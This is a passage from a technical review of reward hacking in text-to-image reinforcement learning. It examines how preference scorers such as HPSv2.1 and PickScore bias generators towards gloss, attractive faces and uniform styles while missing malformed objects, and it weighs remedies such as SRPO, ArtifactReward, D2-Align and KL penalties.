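The words supplied with the code suit HPSv2.1, but PickScore may do worse with them, according to the code's notes. In the paper, HPSv2.1 and PickScore gave comparable visual quality, and plain CLIP gave a smaller improvement. The LAION-style aesthetic predictors take no text, so for one of these Shen and colleagues instead subtracted the score of a slightly noisy copy of the picture. They report that this also reduced the exploitation. A colour bias would presumably cancel because the noisy copy has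 much the same colours as the original.

Even with a common word like "realistic", training rewards whatever separates a "Realistic photo" from a "CG Render" in the scorer's vectors. That probably includes skin texture and natural light. It might also include film grain, shallow focus or the flat lighting of a phone snapshot, which could become proxies for realism if training ran longer. Raters checking for gloss and saturation might not notice this.

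Chen and colleagues replace hand-picked words with a learned vector $b$, which they add to the prompt's vector. To find $b$, they freeze the generator and adjust $b$ until the generator's own pictures score as high as possible. With their settings, and ignoring the rescaling of vectors, the reward uses the text vector $C+2b$. In their comparison, the learned vector did better on every measure than words such as "realistic".

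It is not obvious why this should correct a bias. The original score $f_{img}(x)\cdot C$ stays in the reward at full weight, and the search for $b$ uses no judgement of realism. I read the formula as making $b$ point towards the untrained model's average picture, so that the extra term discourages training from moving too far from it, much as a KL penalty does. If so, the term would limit gloss without targeting it specifically, and would not reduce gloss already in the base model.

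### What other groups found with SRPO

Two groups outside Tencent tested SRPO on FLUX in December 2025, each while promoting a rival method. Ye and colleagues collected 1,000 real photographs with captions, generated pictures from the captions, and had several multimodal language models choose the more realistic of two pictures. These judges chose the base model's pictures over real photographs in 12.6% of comparisons and SRPO's in 40.7%, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart. Three programs for detecting AI-generated images also rated SRPO's pictures as more likely to be real than the base model's. But SRPO's pictures scored lower than the base model's on HPSv2.1 (29.66 against 31.21, on Ye and colleagues' scale) and on HPSv3 (12.43 against 13.58).

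The judges here were machines with blind spots, but they were not the scorers used in training, and their results agree with those of Tencent's raters, so the gain in realism is probably genuine. SRPO is not the only model to show such a gain. FLUX.1 Krea, a version of FLUX tuned on a large set of hand-picked images, won 37.6% of its comparisons with real photographs and did slightly better than SRPO against other generators.

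Chen and colleagues trained SRPO themselves with its default settings and found more side effects. GenEval fell from 0.663 to 0.623, ImageReward from 1.670 to 1.533, and DeQA, a measure of technical image quality, from 4.456 to 4.357. The drop in GenEval is about three times what Shen and colleagues reported, and would be expected if the subtraction removes part of the reward for following the prompt. However, SRPO's pictures scored higher than the base model's on an aesthetic predictor.

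Chen and colleagues also ran a blind study in which 20 people chose the best of five pictures for each of 100 prompts. For detail, people chose the researchers' own method 61.7% of the time and SRPO, which came second, 16.5%. The base model, DanceGRPO and a similar method called Flow-GRPO shared the remaining 21.8%. SRPO's pictures also stayed more varied than DanceGRPO's.

The groups disagree most about aesthetics. Tencent's raters gave SRPO four times as many excellent marks for aesthetics as the base model, while Ye and colleagues write that SRPO still lacks aesthetic quality, though they did not directly test people's opinions. The two groups may mean different things by aesthetic quality. Tencent's rubric reserved the top mark for pictures that a rater would want to save as wallpaper or share, and an entirely realistic snapshot of an ordinary kitchen can fall short of that standard.

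## Malformed objects and missing detail: what the scorers fail to judge

HPSv2.1 seems to reward gloss directly. A scorer can also fail by giving a figure with three arms the same score as a normal one, so training does nothing to remove the extra arm. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of failure from training one generator on several rewards.

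### One generator, four rewards

The generator was Janus-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek that builds a picture piece by piece, as a language model writes text, instead of denoising it. Hong and colleagues trained it for about 3,000 steps in each of four separate runs. One run used HPSv2 (which they call HPS). Another used Grounding DINO (GDino), an object detector that looks for the things a prompt names. A third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The last combined HPS and GDino.

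They tracked eight scorers during training. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic predictor's score but lowered the measures of whether the right objects were present. These scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on GDino or ORM improved the object measures but lowered preference and aesthetic scores. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which were never used as rewards, did not rise consistently in any run.

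The pictures were consistent with these numbers. Optimising for HPS produced vivid backgrounds, dramatic light and oversaturated colour, with objects often in the wrong place. Optimising for GDino and ORM produced simple, rather flat scenes centred on the object, presumably because a plain background makes an object easier to detect. Combining the rewards gave steadier results, but the pictures were still too saturated.

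All four runs also produced malformed objects, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues treat this as a deeper form of reward hacking, but they don't report how often such defects appeared before and after training, which they would need to show that training caused them. Two benchmarks offer a rough substitute. WISE has GPT-4o rate each picture's realism, and EvalAlign has a fine-tuned vision-language model rate how well the content matches reality. The EvalAlign figures come from the supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, which also repeats the experiment on Janus-Pro with 7 billion parameters instead of 1 billion.

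| Reward | WISE realism, 1B | WISE realism, 7B | EvalAlign, 1B | EvalAlign, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.3550 | 0.5470 | 0.7642 | 0.8694 |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.4745 | 0.7569 | 0.8538 |
| GDino | 0.4100 | 0.5170 | 0.7832 | 0.8956 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5800 | 0.7560 | 0.8607 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.4805 | 0.5697 | 0.7840 | 0.8956 |

(The identical 7B figures for GDino and the combination may be a copying mistake.)

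On the small model, every reward raised realism, and the EvalAlign score hardly changed. On the large model, HPS lowered realism by 0.07, though some of that drop could be due to colour rather than malformed objects. These results show that the rewards did not repair the defects and that HPS may have made them worse in the large model, which is the better generator. This is a weaker claim than the one Hong and colleagues make.

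### Which scorers notice a malformed object

To test the scorers, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had judged only one free of artefacts. A scorer earned 1 point for scoring the clean picture higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for scoring the flawed one higher. Accuracy is the average over all pairs. The last column below excludes ties.

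| Scorer | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

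ArtifactReward is the scorer that Hong and colleagues built as a remedy.

HPS and DeQA did no better than random guessing, which would score between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time. GDino and ORM had similar accuracies because they gave both pictures the same score in about seven pairs out of ten, though they were usually right when the scores differed. In GRPO, a group of pictures with equal rewards provides no training signal, so a generator trained on GDino would seldom learn anything about a warped racket.

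The aesthetic predictor scored the malformed picture higher in 118 of the 202 pairs, which is slightly worse than chance. Its known biases may be part of the reason. In a passage quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), Krea, a company that makes image generators, reports finding that the LAION predictor is strongly biased towards pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. Krea still considers such scorers useful for discarding bad images, but warns that a model trained on the images they select picks up these biases. The passage contains no measurements. The malformed pictures in the test pairs might also have softer textures or more blur, but nobody has checked.

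The pairs are imperfect for this purpose because the two pictures differ in more than the defect. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean picture 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. ORM also scored the flawed picture higher, at 1.0 to 0.60, so that picture may have followed the prompt better.

### A bias and a blind spot

A scorer has a blind spot when its score barely changes in response to a defect that people would mark a picture down for. This differs from a bias, where the score rises with a feature that people judging the intended property would not reward. A researcher can test for a blind spot with the same kind of edit used in the saturation test described earlier, for example by adding a sixth finger to see whether the score drops.

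Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that because CLIP learns by matching pictures to captions, it retains mainly the information that helps it find the right caption. This would explain many blind spots, since captions rarely mention details such as a hand having five fingers. Resolution probably matters too, as *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) notes that many common scorers are fine-tuned from low-resolution versions of CLIP. CLIP-H, the starting point for PickScore, shrinks pictures to 224 pixels across, so a finger 20 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel picture ends up about 4 pixels wide. Resolution explains less for Janus-Pro, whose original pictures are only 384 pixels across.

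It is easy to see why training increases a feature that the scorer rewards. A defect that the scorer ignores can also become more common, because it may occur together with something the scorer does reward. In the bell-curve model used earlier for the KL penalty, the mean of any feature $d$ moves by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(d,r)}{\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward and the covariance is taken over the base model's pictures. The feature needs no weight of its own in the reward. Suppose that the reward depends only on how dramatic a pose is, and that more dramatic poses tend to have worse anatomy, with a correlation of 0.3. Both features have a standard deviation of 1, and the worst 10% of the base model's pictures count as malformed. With $\beta=0.5$, training moves the average pose by 2 and the anatomy by 0.6 in the wrong direction. The malformed share rises from 10% to 25%.

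If the correlation is −0.3, the share falls to 3%, and training reduces a defect that the scorer cannot detect. This may be what happened with the small Janus-Pro. When a base model is weak, the pictures with attractive colour may often also have better-formed objects. A stronger model produces fewer malformed objects, so further training may favour crowded scenes and difficult poses that it draws less reliably.

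Even with no correlation, defects can accumulate by chance. A scorer gives the whole picture a single score, so if the highest-scoring picture in a group has good lighting but shows a person with three arms, GRPO makes both features more probable. Over many groups such accidents should roughly cancel, but the reward doesn't correct what remains. A KL penalty limits this drift, but it pulls the model back towards the base model's rate of defects rather than towards zero.

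Krea's developers encountered both problems with a later model. Lee, Millon and colleagues write in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that rewarding only aesthetics and prompt following can produce extra fingers, malformed limbs and distorted text. People spot these at once, but general vision-language models used as judges often miss them. In an earlier training stage that used DPO, the model lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected picture, but at different rates. This widened the gap between the two, which DPO rewards, but moved the model away from what it learned in its original training, and fine-grained artefacts appeared late in the run. The developers changed the DPO loss to reduce this drift. The report gives no figures for either problem.

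A scorer that misses a defect needs a different fix from one that is biased. SRPO subtracts one score from another, which can cancel a shared preference for saturation, but if neither score changes when a hand has an extra finger, the difference between them doesn't change either. Adding a second scorer helps only if that scorer responds to the defect, and GDino seldom does.

### A reward for clean pictures

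ArtifactReward supplies the missing response by asking a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the answers "yes" and "no":

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\log p_{yes}-\log p_{no}}}=\frac{p_{no}}{p_{yes}+p_{no}}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.2 and "no" has 0.6, the reward is 0.75. The remaining 0.2 belongs to other words and is not counted.

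Hong and colleagues used automatic prompt optimisation, which improves the wording of the question put to the model without changing the model's weights. They used about 200 pictures labelled as clean or flawed, and began with a short question about unrealistic-looking artefacts. In each round, a program collects the pictures misclassified with the current question. A language model examines samples of these mistakes, comments on what the question lacks, and writes new versions. The program then scores each version by the log-probability of the correct labels and keeps the best few for the next round. One resulting question directs the model to "irregular lighting, object placement, blending errors" and tells it to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

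The 202 test pairs could include pictures that were used to choose the question, since Hong and colleagues describe no separation between the two sets, and both are small, curated collections of clean and flawed pictures. An accuracy of 0.80 already means one wrong answer in every five pairs, and if the sets overlap, that figure is somewhat too high as an estimate for new pictures. The excess is probably modest, because a few sentences of instructions can't encode 200 pictures.

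The effect on training doesn't depend on that test. These are the WISE ratings for the small Janus-Pro, with and without ArtifactReward as an additional reward:

| Original reward | Realism without | Realism with | Aesthetics without | Aesthetics with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.5760 | 0.6115 | 0.5470 |
| GDino | 0.4100 | 0.5550 | 0.4395 | 0.5065 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5600 | 0.5060 | 0.5095 |
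| HPS and GDino | 0.4805 | 0.5765 | 0.5960 | 0.5210 |

Realism rose in every case. On the larger model trained with HPS, it rose from 0.4745 to 0.6605, well above the base model's 0.5470. On the small model, the aesthetic rating fell only where HPS was part of the reward. On the larger one, it also fell slightly with ORM, from 0.5975 to 0.5840, but much further in the runs that used HPS. This fits Hong and colleagues' explanation that the pictures lost some of their exaggerated colour. If so, that colour had been raising GPT-4o's aesthetic ratings, and part of the fall may reflect the removal of a proxy rather than a loss of beauty. Human ratings would settle the matter, but Hong and colleagues report none, and the judges in their benchmarks are models of the kind that Lee and colleagues found unreliable on malformed limbs.

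ArtifactReward could create a proxy of its own. A picture with one object on a plain background has fewer places for something to go wrong, so a generator could earn the reward by drawing simpler pictures. These runs show no sign of that. The WISE rating for consistency with the prompt rose from 0.2960 to 0.3000 with HPS, and from 0.2905 to 0.3150 with GDino. A longer run, or one that gave ArtifactReward more weight, might turn out differently.

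Other developers have added rewards for specific defects. Lee and colleagues trained a model to detect structural errors and used it alongside rewards for aesthetics, prompt following and legible text. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes checks for known failures, including unrequested garbled text, which some scorers encourage. A single picture may not reveal a drift in style, such as towards photorealism, so the check for this compares the new picture with the base model's picture for the same prompt. A detector can also be used to cancel the reward for a flawed picture. All these methods depend on someone having noticed the defect first.

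### When extra detail lowers the score

Ba and colleagues report a different problem, that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give low scores to richly detailed pictures. These scorers would then be biased against detail rather than insensitive to it, which would make plainness the proxy feature.

One study used language models to add detail about style and setting to 800 prompts, then gave the original and rewritten versions to six generators. For every generator, CLIP, BLIP's matching score, ImageReward, HPS and PickScore gave lower average scores to the pictures from the more detailed prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward dropped from 0.188 to −0.078. The differences were much smaller for stronger generators. With FLUX.1-dev, ImageReward fell from 0.982 to 0.967 and HPS from 0.279 to 0.278.

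Ba and colleagues explain the drop in terms of information. They divide the information in a picture $v$ into a part it shares with the prompt $t$, written $I(v;t)$, and a part that goes beyond the prompt, $I(v|t)$. They then approximate the CLIP score as

$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}$$

If a prompt contains 4 units of information and the picture expresses all of them plus 5 units of its own, the picture scores $4/\sqrt{4\times9}=0.67$. With 12 extra units instead of 5, it scores $4/\sqrt{4\times16}=0.5$, though it follows the prompt just as well.

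The formula is an analogy, since CLIP measures the angle between two vectors, not an amount of information. The intuition is reasonable, because an image vector that also has to represent mist, carved stone and evening light will align less closely with the vector for a prompt that mentions only a castle. But BLIP's matching score and ImageReward don't compare angles, and their scores fell too. Another possible cause is that some of the richer prompts changed the subject slightly. Ba and colleagues filtered their prompts to prevent this. In a larger set made by the same method, experts found that 95% of a sample of pictures met the requirements.

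They propose two replacement scores. ICT, for "image contains text", measures how fully a picture expresses its prompt and stops rising once it does. In the terms above it is $I(v;t)/I(t)$, which equals 1 for both of the example pictures. In practice, they fine-tune CLIP to predict labels based on an existing CLIP score, which they divide by a threshold $\theta$ and cap at 1:

$$\min\left(\frac{\mathrm{CLIP}(v,t)}{\theta},\,1\right)$$

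HP, for "high preference", scores the picture without the prompt. ICT and HP are both trained on 360,000 sets of three pictures. Each set contains a rejected and a chosen picture from the Pick-a-Pic votes, and a new picture that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from an enriched prompt. The new picture always gets an ICT label of 1, and HP learns to rank it first, the chosen picture second and the rejected one last. The final reward is the product of ICT and HP.

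The headline result is an average accuracy of 88.8% for the combined score, against 79.0% for PickScore. The breakdown is less flattering:

| Scorer | Chosen above rejected, % | New picture above chosen, % |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| ICT and HP combined | 66.4 | 100 |

Only the first column tests the scorers against people's votes, and PickScore does clearly better there than the combined score. The second column tests whether a scorer rates the Stable Diffusion 3.5 picture higher, which counts as better because of how Ba and colleagues made it. The new scorers' 100% suggests that they have learned to recognise that generator's style or the effects of enriched prompts. PickScore and HPSv2 rated the detailed new picture higher about three times in four, so they don't always penalise detail when the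 picture is better in other ways.

Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on each of the new scores, and ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred the HP-trained model to the base model in 70.9% of comparisons, and the model trained on the combined reward to the base model in 67.3%. They also preferred the combined-reward model to one trained on PickScore in 71.4%. Training on PickScore had added detail too, but it distorted colour and style, so not all of the older scorers lead to the sparse pictures that Ba and colleagues had warned about.

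ICT is designed to remove the penalty for detail. HP adds a reward for whatever distinguishes the Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures from older ones, which includes better drawing but probably also ornament and a polished finish. Once a picture includes everything in its prompt, ICT is at its maximum, so any further increase in the reward has to come from HP. JPEG files from the HP-trained model were about 7% larger than the base model's. Ba and colleagues count this as richer detail, but clutter and noise also make files larger.

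## Loss of variety: the same face, style and lighting for every prompt

A scorer rates one picture at a time, so a generator can lose most of its variety without any single picture getting a lower score. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, saw this when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore. Without a KL penalty, PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.41 on test prompts. The aesthetic predictor's score rose from 5.39 to 6.15, and DeQA's measure of technical quality from 4.07 to 4.16. Yet the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. With a KL penalty, the model kept its variety and still reached a PickScore of 23.31, only about 6% less of a gain.

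Averaging the scores of individual pictures cannot reveal a loss of variety, because a hundred copies of an excellent picture have an excellent average. Measuring variety requires comparing pictures with one another.

### One prompt or many

Training can destroy two kinds of variety, for different reasons. Variety for one prompt is how much the pictures differ when only the starting noise changes. Variety across prompts is how much they differ when the prompts ask for different things, such as a Baroque painting and a Japanese woodblock print.

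Without a KL penalty, the ideal trained model makes only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt, even if the scorer is perfect. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, measured how much variety is lost in real training, also with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and PickScore. Their main measure of variety uses DreamSim, a network that estimates how different two pictures look to people. This measure fell from 0.647 to 0.376 with ordinary GRPO and to 0.401 with a KL penalty, so the penalty prevented less than a tenth of the loss.

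They explain that the training program computes the penalty only on pictures the model currently makes, so once the model stops making a certain kind of picture, the penalty's gradient does not bring it back. This result is less encouraging than the one in *Flow-GRPO*, which judged variety from sample pictures and training curves rather than a diversity score. Differences in the strength of the penalty may explain some of the disagreement.

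Optimising for a perfect scorer should preserve variety across prompts, since the best Baroque painting looks nothing like the best woodblock print. If the two converge, the scorer probably favours some look regardless of the prompt. Suppose a score adds a bonus for bright, glossy pictures to a measure of how well the picture matches the prompt, and the prompt asks for a dark portrait. A dark portrait gets 0.25 for the match and 0.02 for its look, a total of 0.27. A bright one scores higher, with 0.22 for the match and 0.08 for its look, a total of 0.30. The same bonus can outweigh a request for muted colours or an ink drawing, though every resulting picture may be attractive.

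Chen and colleagues named this loss of variety "preference mode collapse" in December 2025, in the paper that introduced their learned correction vector. They define it as a form of reward hacking in which a model converges on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs. (In statistics, a mode is a peak in a probability distribution.) They presented the paper at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, also uses the term and describes Chen and colleagues' DivGenBench as the first benchmark designed to evaluate the collapse.

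### Four measures of variety

DivGenBench has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety. The prompts ask for specific, different things, whereas most existing benchmarks test quality or measure how much results vary for vague prompts.

The face prompts request a portrait with a given age, ethnicity, gender and feature, such as arched eyebrows. ArcFace, a face recognition network, turns each generated face into a vector. The Identity Divergence Score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of faces so, despite its name, a lower score means more varied faces.

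Each style prompt names one of 27 painting styles. A program matches every generated picture to the painting closest to it in style from a large collection of real paintings, then counts how many different paintings it has matched. From this count it estimates what share of the collection an unlimited number of generated pictures would match. Style coverage is this estimate divided by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings. A model with a coverage of 1 would have as wide a range of styles as the real paintings.

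The layout prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind, such as three boats on a white background. For several pictures from the same prompt, Grounding DINO draws a box $b$ around each object, and a program pairs up the boxes in every two pictures $i$ and $j$ to find their overlap:

$$\text{similarity}(i,j)=\frac{\text{total overlap of the paired boxes}}{\max(n_i,n_j)}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of objects found in picture $i$, overlap is shared area divided by combined area, and the layout score is one minus the average similarity. It is the only one of the four scores that measures variety for a single prompt, but it also counts errors in the number of objects as variety, such as when a model draws three boats in one picture and five in the next.

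The tone prompts contain keywords for saturation, contrast and brightness. The score is the sum of the standard deviations of these three quantities across all the pictures. It doesn't measure whether the dark pictures came from prompts with keywords for darkness.

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX on HPSv2.1 with four methods and obtained these results:

| Model | HPSv2.1 | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variance |
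|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D2-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most variety. Its style coverage fell by three quarters, from 0.179 to 0.044, and its tonal variance by more than half, from 0.408 to 0.168. DanceGRPO lost less on every measure. Sample pictures from both models show nearly the same face for prompts that describe different people, and their usual bright finish even where the prompt asked for black and white. Flow-GRPO's settings came from a configuration for PickScore, so a run tuned for HPSv2.1 might have kept more variety.

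SRPO, which subtracts the score an image gets under an unwanted description, increased variety in faces, styles and layout but reduced it in tone. This fits its training target, since a model trained towards realistic photographs is less likely to produce neon colours.

Adding the CLIP score as a second reward restored much of the tonal variance, bringing it to 0.316 for Flow-GRPO and 0.344 for DanceGRPO. Flow-GRPO's style coverage also rose, to 0.133, but DanceGRPO's fell further, to 0.108.

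Human evaluators also noticed the loss of variety. Twenty evaluators looked at 80 sets of pictures and chose the model that best showed the requested diversity. For tone, they chose untrained FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3%, Flow-GRPO 7.7%, and D2-Align, the researchers' own method, 33.7%.

### How D2-Align changes the score

D2-Align replaces hand-picked control words with a learned vector $b$. Chen and colleagues began by observing that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers HPSv2.1's score for a glossy picture.

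In the first stage, FLUX stays frozen and training adjusts only $b$, which is the same for every prompt. The program takes the prompt's text vector $C$ and shifts it both ways, rescaling each result to length one:

$$e_+=\frac{C+b}{\|C+b\|},\qquad e_-=\frac{C-b}{\|C-b\|}$$

It then starts at $e_-$ and moves towards $e_+$, but goes half as far again:

$$\tilde{C}=e_-+1.5\,(e_+-e_-)=1.5\,e_+-0.5\,e_-$$

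Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between two noise estimates in much the same way. For example, let $C=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,0.5)$. Then $e_+$ is about $(0.89,0.45)$, 27 degrees from $C$, and $\tilde{C}$ is about $(0.89,0.89)$, 45 degrees from $C$.

The guided score is the cosine similarity between $\tilde{C}$ and the picture's vector. The program reconstructs FLUX's pictures from known noise, much as Direct-Align does. Training adjusts $b$ for 3,000 steps to maximise the guided score.

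The second stage freezes $b$ and trains FLUX for only 20 steps to raise the guided score. The trained model had more variety than untrained FLUX on all four measures, and its ordinary HPSv2.1 score still rose to 0.343. In the blind study described earlier, people chose its pictures as best overall 48.2% of the time, but as best for colour only 29.0%.

### Why would maximising a score remove its bias?

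The first stage is puzzling. A correction for gloss should lower the score of glossy pictures, as "realistic" did. But $b$ is trained to raise the score of whatever FLUX produces, and FLUX's pictures are already rather glossy.

With the simplified text vector $C+2b$ given earlier, the average guided score over FLUX's pictures is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_{img}(x)\cdot C\big]+2\,\bar{f}\cdot b$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average of their vectors. Only the second term depends on $b$, and for a given length it is largest when $b$ points in the direction of $\bar{f}$. The second stage therefore adds a bonus for resembling FLUX's average picture, and the bonus is the same whatever the prompt. Taken by itself, that would be a reward for uniformity.

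Even if the bonus works as an anchor, like a KL penalty, it should at best preserve FLUX's variety, whereas D2-Align increased it.

The vector also makes the reward depend less on the original, biased score. Cosine similarity ignores the length of $\tilde{C}$, so adding a new component reduces the weight of the old one. In the small example, the weight on $C$ falls from 1 to 0.71, and the direction of $b$ also gets a weight of 0.71.

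In their most useful test, Chen and colleagues added the learned vector to DanceGRPO and changed nothing else. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205, tonal variance from 0.259 to 0.437, and GenEval from 0.522 to 0.641. This shows that the vector has an effect, and that the benefit doesn't depend on D2-Align's short training run. But the final HPSv2.1 score fell from 0.361 to 0.319, leaving less than a fifth of the original gain. DanceGRPO without the vector might also have kept most of its variety if training had stopped at 0.319. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from correcting the direction of training and how much from slowing the optimisation of HPSv2.1.

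Their other tests have the same gap. The vector worked reliably only after about 2,000 steps of its own training, which suggests that an arbitrary small shift is not enough, though $b$ may just have grown longer by then. They chose the scale of 1.5 because it gave the best HPSv2.1 and PickScore results, neither of which measures variety. A random vector of the same length, or $\bar{f}$ itself, would have been a more informative comparison than hand-picked words. Scoring a natural and a glossy version of the same picture, with and without $b$, would show directly whether the vector removes the bias.

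Part of the extra variety may come from better prompt following. The DivGenBench prompts specify the variation required, so a model that produces a more recognisable Baroque picture scores higher for style coverage. D2-Align's CLIP score rose from 0.315 to 0.323, which is consistent with this, although its GenEval score fell slightly, to 0.636.

### People nobody asked for

A prompt usually leaves a lot open, and training can fill these gaps with whatever the scorer rates highly. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) describes two examples. The paper's scorer, DiNa-LRM, reuses the network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and evaluates the compressed version of a picture, so the picture doesn't need to be decoded into pixels. It was trained on about 800,000 human choices. On average over four test sets, it predicted preferences correctly 71.5% of the time, compared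 with 74.8% for HPSv3 and 69.5% for PickScore.

They then used it to train the same generator with a faster version of Flow-GRPO. By step 780, the model sometimes put people into scenes whose prompts didn't mention any. It also drifted strongly towards anime and illustration unless the prompt asked for realism or a photograph. The team had noticed that the scorer tended to score pictures with people in them higher, which would explain the insertions. They don't report how many pictures were affected.

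PickScore, the held-out scorer, at first rose with the reward, then stalled and in some cases declined, while the reward levelled off or fluctuated. In separate 150-step runs with ReFL, both scores were still rising and the researchers saw no obvious reward hacking. A developer who tested only short runs would therefore have missed the problem.

A stalled held-out score is a late and indirect warning. PickScore is also based on human choices, so it may share the preference for people or illustration, and it would not fall merely because the pictures had all become alike. Counting the people in pictures whose prompts mention none would be a more direct check. The researchers found that a KL penalty, limits on the size of each update, and ReFL's original denoising loss all helped delay the exploitation. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes the loss of variety to scoring each picture separately,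 and that paper and others have tried rewards computed on whole sets of images.

### Is the popular look what voters want?

One could object that this loss of variety isn't a failure, because if most voters prefer bright pictures of attractive people, a model that makes them is doing what it was trained to do.

There is evidence that voters prefer attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants gave higher ranks to the faces they considered more attractive, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. The scorers have learned the same preference. When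 the researchers edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with HPSv2.1's score, at 0.68.

Attractive faces may be part of what a developer wants if the goal is appealing pictures, but they are a proxy if the goal is image quality. The people who cast the votes also favour attractive faces. The saturation test proposed earlier would be less reliable here, because raters asked about quality may reward attractiveness without meaning to.

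Voters compare two pictures made for the same prompt. They never see pictures for many different prompts together, so their votes contain no information about whether they would want them all to look alike. A person can choose the glossier picture every time and still dislike a set in which every picture is glossy.

Training also exaggerates majority preferences. Suppose that 60% of voters prefer a glossy picture to a muted one, and that the base model makes both equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference is $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.405$, and the ideal trained model makes glossy and muted pictures in the ratio $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, 60% of its pictures are glossy, matching the vote. This rises to 69% with $\beta=0.5$ and 98% with $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.1$, the 40% of voters who prefer muted pictures almost never get one, even though the scores correctly reflect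 the votes.

The objection is weakest when the prompt explicitly asks for something else. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and searched for starting noise that raised the HPSv2.1 score. The average attractiveness of the faces, estimated by a classifier on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though the pictures no longer matched the prompt.

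Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested 300 prompts that asked for unconventional looks, such as poor lighting or clashing colours, and compared each result with a picture made from a plain version of the prompt. For FLUX trained with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP, a vision-language model judged that in about 64% of cases the picture from the unconventional prompt matched that prompt no better than the plain picture did. HPSv2.1 picked the better match in only 56.5% of pairs, compared with 91.3% for an ordinary CLIP model. Since CLIP could recognise the requested looks, the prompts were not too difficult for a model of this kind, and preference training appears to have made HPSv2.1 worse at rewarding those looks.

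A popular default is easier to defend when the prompt doesn't specify a look. A user who types "a cat" and wants one picture loses little if the model always draws the cat that most people like, but one who asks for four pictures to choose from will get four nearly identical cats.

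## Remedies that do not name the exploited feature: pairwise, set-level and multi-reward training

Control words and questions about artefacts only help against faults that someone has already noticed. Other researchers keep the existing scorers but change how training uses their scores, to guard against faults that no one has noticed yet.

### What the KL penalty costs

The KL penalty is the standard method of this kind. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues compute it at each denoising step, where the trained model and the base model both draw from bell curves of the same width. The divergence then depends only on the distance between the two centres, which follows from the networks' predictions $v_\theta$ and $v_{ref}$. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, it simplifies to

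$$\mathrm{KL}=k\,\Delta t\,\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|v_\theta-v_{ref}\|^2$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the length of the step, and the constant $k$ depends on how much fresh noise the sampler adds. At any one step, the penalty depends on the size of the change in the prediction but not its direction. As in the earlier bell-curve example, a larger $\beta$ therefore shrinks changes towards gloss and towards better lettering in the same proportion.

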